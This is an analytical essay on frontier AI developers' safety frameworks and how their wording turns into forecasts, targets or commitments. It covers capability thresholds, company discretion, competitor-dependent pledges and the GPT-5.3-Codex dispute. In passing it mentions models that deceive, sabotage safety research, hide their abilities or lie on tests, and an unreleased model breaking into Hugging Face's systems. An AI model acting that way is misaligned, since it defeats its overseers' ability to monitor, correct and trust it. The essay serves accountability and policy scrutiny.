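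The case for the pledge rests on what it achieved before it was tested. Anthropic credits the old policy with better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. thezvi thinks this record shows that even softly binding commitments were valuable, as long as Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. The case against the pledge is that nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good rules for 2026. A company that has committed to the wrong safeguard must either waste effort on it or break its word. Karnofsky also argues that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's risk judgements, because admitting that a model was dangerous could have halted the company.

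Whether Anthropic was right to drop the pledge depends mostly on what a pause by one company would accomplish. Kaplan said Anthropic felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky expects that pausing alone today would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a leading company can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has stopped competing.

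Karnofsky disagrees with people who describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would prefer that all of them slowed down but none wants to slow down alone. If they are right, a company that announced it would no longer be the first to slow down might destroy a chance of cooperation. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and would not slow down whatever Anthropic did. If he is right, the pledge had little power to bring others along. Much of his case depends on this claim, but outsiders can't check it because he doesn't name the companies.

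Karnofsky thinks it could be right for Anthropic to pause unilaterally in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about them. He doesn't want Anthropic to commit to pausing in those circumstances because he has little confidence that he could define them well. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection applies here. Others should be able to rely on a commitment when conditions are unfavourable, and a company that waits to decide will face the same pressure that the commitment was supposed to guard against. thezvi fears that other companies' conduct will become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk. Chris Painter of METR, who likes the new emphasis on public risk reports, worries that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

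Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about how people should react when a company loosens a commitment. Karnofsky wants them to judge the revision on its merits, without a presumption against it. But thezvi points out that only the prospect of public anger deterred the company from withdrawing its pledge. If people asked only whether each new rule was sensible, a voluntary commitment would restrict a company no more than its current opinion does.

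### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still makes some commitments to delay, but in version 3.4, now in force, they depend on what its competitors do. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research.

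If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor adopts, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

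Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model before its safeguards are ready. Two rivals are three months behind, one with excellent safeguards and the other with poor ones. Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither commitment to delay applies. Under the 2023 pledge, it would have had to pause. Anthropic gave this kind of close race with at least one careless competitor as its reason for the rewrite, so the new commitments don't cover the case it considers likely.

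Even if Anthropic has a clear lead, its promise to delay may not protect people for long. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant, and delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to finish its safeguards, the obligation would lapse before they were ready.

Anthropic would still have some duties in the close race. If it justified going ahead largely by arguing that its models added little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to explicitly approve the Risk Report. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies even partly on that argument, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties resemble the conditions on the old escape clause. Anthropic can also do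 more than it has promised. In April 2026 it added that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases. That is a statement of intention, and Anthropic described it as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy.

Kaplan presents the new terms as a commitment to do as well as competitors or better, provided that all of them are openly doing the right thing. This doesn't reassure thezvi, because matching other companies doesn't make a model safe. He and Habryka would like Anthropic to write "intending" instead of "committed". Thomas suggests "committed to under this policy", which is more accurate for the duties in the document, since Anthropic would breach the policy if it ignored them without first changing the text. Karnofsky expects the competitor commitments to have little effect in either direction. He describes them mainly as a signal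 of intentions, and notes that Anthropic will rarely know much about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards.

Other developers make their safeguards depend on competitors too. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework presents some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. Google DeepMind adds that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt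 similar ones.

| Policy | When competitors' conduct matters | Effect on the developer's safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
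| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay if its own safeguards fall short | Clear or strong evidence about rivals |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards | Confirm the facts, add no meaningful risk, announce the change and stay ahead of the rival |
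| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own | None comparable to OpenAI's |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those written since 2024. It requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival it is responding to, but if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still meet this requirement. The clause also requires OpenAI not to add meaningful risk, which is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that requirement.

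The policies also differ in what they require when a developer doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, and without that evidence it may proceed.

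## Capability thresholds and who decides they are crossed

Most of the safety commitments that developers still make are conditional, so they require nothing until somebody decides that a model has met the condition, usually a capability threshold such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A threshold by itself only describes a capability. It is not a forecast that a model will reach it, a target to aim for, or a commitment to do anything.

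A capability threshold needs a forecast, a judgement and a commitment to work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the forecast and the commitment in a table. In the row for High biological and chemical capability, the first column describes a model that can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The next column contains the forecast that biological and chemical terror attacks would become significantly more likely and more frequent. The last column lists what OpenAI requires in response, including safeguards against misuse before release. The table leaves out the judgement that a particular model fits the description, because somebody has to make it separately for each model.

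A developer may have to move a threshold if its forecast of harm changes. In 2023, Anthropic considered ASL-3 safeguards necessary if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running on its own. By October 2024, it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require them. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing.

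The judgement that a threshold has been crossed matters even more. Suppose a company firmly promises to stop training any model that becomes "extremely dangerous". If the company alone decides what counts as extremely dangerous, the promise is weak, because the company can keep training a model for as long as it avoids concluding that the model fits that description.

### Who makes the judgement

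OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one it sets an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as trials by outside experts. Its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

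At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

Developers have good reasons not to let a test score decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Tests only approximate the ability that matters, and OpenAI treats any one result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to get better performance from it. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new risks or be too cautious.

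The people who judge whether a threshold has been crossed also have the most to lose. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic under the old pledge, though he doesn't believe it led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed what OpenAI's text demands, allows and merely encourages, and reached the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. One provision that supports this conclusion lets OpenAI's leadership accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

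A numerical threshold removes only some of this discretion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent. That may be a coincidence, but a developer that knows the limit can also train a model to meet it.

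Companies also decide when to test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, Google replied that its earlier ones applied, and later added that it had run more. Even with the scores public, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google thought the update required new evaluations under its framework.

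### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research combines many judgements in one condition. A model crosses it, and counts as "highly capable", if it could replace the company's researchers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold can also be crossed by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, a condition that has several parts.

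| Part of the definition | What Anthropic has to judge |
|---|---|
| It will "observe" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | How fast AI is improving now |
| Or it will "expect" double the rate | How fast AI will improve, which is a forecast |
| Double the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI | What would have happened in a world without AI researchers |
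| Double the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models | How fast AI improved in the past |
| Automation is "plausible" as a substantial cause | Whether more staff or computing power could explain the change instead |
| The trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration | What will happen next, which is another forecast |

The words "or expect" make the threshold more protective by letting Anthropic act before the acceleration shows up in finished models, but they also make the trigger depend on the company's own opinion. If Anthropic expects progress to run at 1.9 times the old rate, it hasn't crossed the threshold, and nobody outside can show that it should have expected 2.1. The comparison with a world without AI help is even harder to check, because researchers at the leading companies now use AI every day and nobody can observe how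 fast they would work without it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

A footnote in the current version gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and better algorithms make training three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so Anthropic multiplies nine by nine to get 81, rather than multiplying nine by two.

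Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

Double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

The other reading gives a much lower bar. If AI makes researchers so productive that algorithms improve ninefold in a year, which is two years' worth, while computing power still grows threefold, the scaleup is 27-fold, or one and a half normal years. To reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth. Anthropic could therefore be well short of its threshold even if its researchers became twice as productive.

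Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, although its changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to match what it had intended. In July it revised the definition again to address the case where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the previous ninefold. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress that has held steady might not accelerate.

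Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Much still depends on it, including Anthropic's promises to delay and its duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. That duty begins when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so outsiders gain a right to check this judgement only after Anthropic has made it.

OpenAI's definition is easier to measure. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. An outsider could roughly check this from the release dates, but nobody could confirm it until the company had already had months of extremely fast progress. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is about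 as vague as anything in Anthropic's definition.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about three months after it forecast that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

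The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. It completed 80 per cent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It still failed some of the hardest simulations, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by the testing firm Irregular. Sam Altman was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

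Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described these safeguards as protection against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework.

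OpenAI had explained in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability on substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

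The disagreement is about how two columns of the framework's table relate to each other.

| Text on High cybersecurity | The critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column: require High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | Any model at High needs them if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company | Only a model that also has long-range autonomy needs them |
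| Risk column: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks | This describes a danger and sets no condition | This sets a condition for the safeguards |

The critics' reading fits the wording better. The safeguards column already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could have added autonomy beside it. OpenAI's reading is somewhat consistent with the purpose of the safeguards. If a model needs long-range autonomy to cause a certain harm, a company might reasonably apply the safeguards against that harm only to models with that autonomy.

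An appendix to the framework also counts against OpenAI. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and it suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. A developer whose model lacks autonomy would therefore still have to show that its safeguards are sufficient, though the lack of autonomy would help it do so. OpenAI would have struggled to show this, because it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, wouldn't have been adequate for the safeguards report it would have needed. If the critics have read the framework correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting a breach.

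There was also some evidence of autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. Neither finding proves that the model could have carried out a serious attack alone, but together they make the lack of good tests harder to overlook.

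thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had objected in 2025 when OpenAI moved long-range autonomy out of its main risk categories and into a list of subjects for research. Autonomy was emerging quickly, thezvi argued, and belonged at the top level. Ten months later, OpenAI relied on this less closely tracked ability to decide whether a commitment applied.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that thezvi and Steven Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, reached the same view. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project also argued. OpenAI instead published its interpretation with the model, so nobody had time to object.

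California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the dispute could have led to an official finding. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model is released. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework, and in August it was still planning the next version.

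### Was an internal model already Critical?

The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models used inside the company. They also said OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines, which would mean it had a Critical-level model without saying so.

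Under OpenAI's framework, the company can continue development at the High threshold if it has suitable security. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The descriptions of the two levels differ much less than the responses to them. A model is High if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacks on "hardened targets" given only a general goal. A model can also reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. One successful break-in could be evidence for either level. To choose between them, someone has to decide how well protected the victim was and whether the method was new, and OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" or "novel" in the framework.

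OpenAI addressed the question indirectly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. It wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, and that Astra, which it now thought might be Critical, had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not explain how it had applied the disputed words to the break-in, so critics had no reasoning to examine. The critics had not shown that the model involved was Critical either, since a model can succeed against one company without meeting the full description.

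OpenAI later accepted the Critical label for Astra. On 7 August it paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet new security controls. It reported on 18 August that many of these tasks were still on hold but that some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard. According to OpenAI, it restarted a large training run on 28 August that it had held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model was Critical.

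OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI did not necessarily break it by never stopping all work on Astra. OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it could argue that this list ended the duty to halt almost as soon as it began. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a list alone couldn't have met all of OpenAI's duties, and OpenAI did much more than write one. Still, OpenAI decided whether the halt applied, what would end it, and whether the new safeguards were good enough.

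In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical. That forecast seems to have been wrong. When OpenAI announced the rewrite, Axios observed that models were already approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

### Applying safeguards as a precaution

Developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under precautionary activation, they apply the safeguards anyway because they can't rule out that it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

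Anthropic had prepared for this seven months earlier by changing what its staff had to prove. Version 2 of its policy required them to make "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far" from each threshold. If they couldn't, the model got stronger safeguards, even if nobody had proved it was dangerous.

The case for this approach is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, while missing ones could allow a disaster. Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold would add a 1 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage, which is within the range OpenAI uses to define severe harm. The expected damage is $2 billion, so if safeguards costing $100 million would prevent it, they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 5 per cent.

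$100 million ÷ $2 billion = 5%

If the only protection were a halt that cost $1.5 billion, the chance would have to be above 75 per cent to justify it. So a developer can sensibly act on weaker evidence when the response costs less. But the company pays for the halt, while the public would suffer most of the damage, so a company that counts only its own losses will ask for more evidence than it should.

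OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity ability than about its long-range autonomy. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied safeguards against misuse. It also lacked good tests to rule out long-range autonomy, but it relied on the absence of evidence and didn't apply the safeguards against misalignment. Had OpenAI used the same standard for both, it would have applied those safeguards too, and the argument about its wording would have mattered much less.

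In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but found this judgement "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

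When a company adds safeguards as a precaution because it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, readers may not know how likely the company thinks that is. The phrase is as vague about probability as "plausible". A company that always acts as a precaution may never have to say that a model is dangerous, and it can relax the safeguards later without appearing to contradict itself. It could avoid both problems by publishing its probability estimate and the evidence that would lead it to remove the safeguards.

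### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI made a commitment that depends on a forecast of another developer's progress. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, to avoid a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI left the details to be worked out case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

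A forecast is a sensible trigger because OpenAI's help would be of little use after the rival had finished. The suggested trigger includes a probability and a period, which most forecasts in safety plans lack. But OpenAI didn't specify whose forecast would count. If its own executives make it, they can put the rival's chances at 45 per cent and keep competing without breaking any promise, even if the rival succeeds a year later. They would also have to judge whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help.

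People at Google DeepMind have made forecasts close to the suggested trigger. Shane Legg gives a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, just short of better than even, and Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Neither man predicted that Google DeepMind would reach AGI before OpenAI, and Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar than the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is right that GPT-6 Astra already amounts to AGI, no rival can now get there first, so the condition for OpenAI's promise can never be met.

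## Sentences that can be read as more than one kind

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex because they interpreted the relationship between two columns of a table differently. A change of verb from one page to another can also lead to conflicting readings. For example, Anthropic describes monitoring its own AI development as something it will do, aims to do and expects to have done.

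### "Eyes on everything"

"Eyes on everything" is the planned system of central records that AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic lists it under "We will" in the policy's table, in the row for models that can automate research. A reader could therefore take it as an if-then commitment to have the monitoring running by the time a model has that ability.

The roadmap's wording is weaker. Anthropic puts the same item under the heading "Moving toward", sets a target date of 1 January 2027, and writes "We aim to establish" the records. The heading matters as much as the verb, because Anthropic could build half the system by January and so move toward the state without achieving it.

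Further down the page, Anthropic writes that by the time AI can automate research, "we expect to have accomplished most of the goals listed above, including" five items, one of which is monitoring that gives it "eyes on everything". This could mean that Anthropic expects to finish all five items, or only most of a list that contains them. On the second reading, the forecast could come true without the monitoring.

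In a footnote, Anthropic calls the contents of the policy's column "commitments", but adds that the column only summarises plans set out elsewhere. The monitoring is therefore still a target, as it is in the roadmap.

If the monitoring isn't ready on 1 January, Anthropic will have missed a target but not broken a commitment. It would break a commitment if it hid the miss, because it has committed to reporting missed goals in its Risk Reports. It would also break one if the work was late and it made no effort to avoid weakening the goal for that reason alone. If its managers already believe they will probably miss the date, "we expect" is misleading now, even if they end up meeting it.

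The most charitable explanation is that a single "We will" introduces a mixed list. Besides the monitoring, the list includes publishing Risk Reports, which is a commitment, and better internal red-teaming, which was a roadmap goal. On this reading, Anthropic has decided to build the monitoring, is working towards a date, and thinks it will probably succeed. Those three things are compatible. Only the word "commitments" is wrong, and "commitments and goals" would have avoided the problem. This explanation is probably right, because a company trying to pass off its goals as promises would hardly have written, three pages earlier, that roadmap goals aren't hard commitments.

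### What the verbs convey

Safety plans mostly use eight verbs to express forecasts, targets and commitments. Without other clues, a reader can reasonably interpret them as follows, from firmest to weakest.

| Verb | Ordinary meaning | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The company accepts an obligation | Commitment |
| Will | The company is going to act, or something is going to happen | Commitment or forecast, depending on the subject |
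| Plan | The company has decided to act and has worked out some steps | Target |
| Intend | The company has decided to act | Closest to a target |
| Aim | The company is trying to reach a result | Target |
| Strive | The company is making an effort to reach a result | Target |
| Expect | The company thinks something will probably happen | Forecast |
| Hope | The company would like something to happen | None of the three |

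"Hope" belongs outside the scheme because people can hope for things they think are unlikely and are doing nothing to bring about. When Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet its roadmap targets, only "expects" indicates how likely that is.

Sentences with "will" are the hardest to classify, and the subject of the sentence is often the best guide to which kind it is. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes of AI systems that "will soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". OpenAI can't be promising this, so the sentence is a forecast. Later it writes that if a system seems likely to cross a threshold, "we will start to work on safeguards". The company can do this itself, and the document sets out its rules, so the sentence is best read as a commitment.

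A date or a measurable result also helps readers tell a commitment from a statement of intent. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI is the subject of the sentence and controls the outcome, but it set no deadline, so readers learn little more than what the company intended.

Some sentences combine "will" with a verb such as "aim" or "strive". Anthropic writes that it "will aim to minimize redactions" in its Risk Reports, and that it "will strive" to avoid weakening its roadmap. "Will" applies to the effort and the other verb to the result, so Anthropic has promised to try. A company that did very little after writing "we will aim" would have broken a promise, whereas if it had written only "we aim", it would have had a target it didn't take seriously.

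Context can change what any of these verbs means. In October 2024, Anthropic used "will" throughout several paragraphs about the safeguards it was preparing for its next safety level, as in "Our deployment safeguards will employ a defense-in-depth strategy". It introduced these paragraphs as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans. To anyone who saw them without that introduction, they would have looked like a list of promises.

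OpenAI's account of its new monitoring says that when the system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This is the most demanding sentence in the passage, although "expect" is one of the weakest verbs. The word can express a forecast, but an employer who uses it this way is giving staff an instruction.

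In two sentences of its July 2026 roadmap update, Anthropic uses three different verbs for its duty to publish changes to Claude's Constitution. The update concerns when Anthropic "must" publish them. Anthropic says it had "planned" to do so within 90 days of an internal change, and specifies that it "will" do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. In October it returned to "we plan". The deadline is exact and Anthropic controls whether it meets it, so outsiders could easily check a commitment to it, but they can't be sure that Anthropic has made one.

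OpenAI's framework has an ambiguity much like the one in Anthropic's footnote. The order to "halt further development" appears in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and people may depart from guidelines for a good reason. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the framework, described the High and Critical levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". The order is better read as a commitment, because OpenAI writes elsewhere in the framework that models at these levels "must have" adequate safeguards. OpenAI could still cite the column heading to argue that the order is only a guideline.

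Some sentences leave out who has to act. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any company continues a certain type of frontier training run. OpenAI doesn't specify who should require it, so it could be asking for a law, proposing an industry standard or announcing a rule for itself. Two sentences later, the paper calls the most rigorous form of such documentation "an aspirational north star", which is a distant target.

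Anthropic keeps the kinds separate in some statements. In its roadmap, it writes that "we can and will maintain the rigor of our protections" against biological and chemical misuse, but that it cannot assure how well they will work against future attackers. It commits to its own conduct but not to a result that depends on other people. It also "hopes and expects" that the protections will remain sufficient, which is clearly worded as a forecast.

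### How five developers word the same two rules

Every framework has to cover when the developer tests its models and what happens if safeguards aren't ready. The frameworks differ more in wording than in their rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its Frontier AI Framework on 8 April, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The details of the policy xAI adopted in August 2025 come from Gallagher's account.

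| Developer | If safeguards aren't ready | When it tests models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We won't deploy" a High model; at Critical, "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards | "Prior to deployment", for every model the framework covers |
| Google DeepMind | A model "will be deemed" acceptable if the company judges the safeguards good enough | "Prior to the first external deployment", and again after some major changes |
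| Anthropic | "We will delay" in two competitive situations; otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing" | Sets a timetable for reports: "every 3-6 months", with extra analyses for some new models |
| Meta | "We would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are" in place and validated | "Throughout development", and before some limited trials with users |
| xAI | Rules out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | The limit on deployment implies a test beforehand |

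OpenAI's "won't" is the plainest wording in the first column, and a breach would be easy to describe. Google DeepMind and Meta say when a model may go ahead, but neither writes "only when" in these passages. Most people would still infer that the model may not go ahead otherwise, just as a parent who says "you can borrow the car when you've passed your test" has ruled out borrowing it sooner. But a commitment not to release a dangerous model is too important to leave to inference.

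Meta is clearer later in its document, where it writes that certain measures "must be implemented before the model can be considered for deployment". This is a firm rule, but the introduction words it more weakly. Busy readers are likely to expect the opposite, with the promise in the introduction and the qualifications in the details.

Google DeepMind decides whether a model's security is "deemed" acceptable, though the word doesn't make this clear. The protection may reach the "recommended security level", or the company may "otherwise assess" that it is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give to similar models. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarised this change by saying that the company "commits to a higher security standard". Google DeepMind has recommended the standard to itself and kept the right to use another,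 which is considerably weaker than committing to it. A specialist newsletter made this mistake in a friendly summary, so a general reader could easily make it too.

Most of the companies write about testing in the present tense. OpenAI writes that every covered model "undergoes" the tests, and Google DeepMind writes that "we conduct" an assessment. The present tense can describe a habit, as in "we eat at seven", or state a rule, as in "players remain seated". Reading it as a rule is fairer in a framework, since the document would otherwise have little purpose. But a company that skipped a test could still say that it had only described its usual practice.

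The exceptions to Google DeepMind's assessment matter more than the tense used to describe it. The company may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the risk. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if its abilities have grown materially and the company believes this could undermine its earlier case for safety. A leap in test scores alone, like the one that prompted questions about Deep Think, therefore wouldn't require a new assessment.

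OpenAI's rule is tied to deployment, but it also covers some models during development "if justified by our forecasts and threat models", so OpenAI's commitment to test those models depends partly on its own forecasts. Meta promises to monitor its models throughout development, which is the broadest promise about timing in the table, but it says it has no "fixed set of evaluations", so it hasn't committed to any particular test. This may be sensible when tests go out of date within months, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that Meta has tested too little.

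Anthropic has committed to deadlines for its reports and analyses more than for the tests behind them. If it finds that a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than those it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model in the meantime. thezvi complained of version 3.0 that "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here". Anthropic's "will" is a firm commitment to publish an argument about risk, but readers used to OpenAI's wording may take it as a commitment to passing a test.

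### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

The risk of confusing two kinds of statement was already clear in July 2023, when OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment*. In it, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that they would lead a new team working on how to make AI systems follow human intent even when the systems are much smarter than people. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, but called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that they were "not guaranteed to succeed", so it was plainly a target.

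OpenAI also wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years. People outside the company widely read this as a commitment. They were right to, even though OpenAI didn't use the word "promise", because it named an exact share of a resource it could allocate as it chose. The caveat about the research's success didn't apply to the compute.

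The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Fortune's sources said nobody had made clear how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year.

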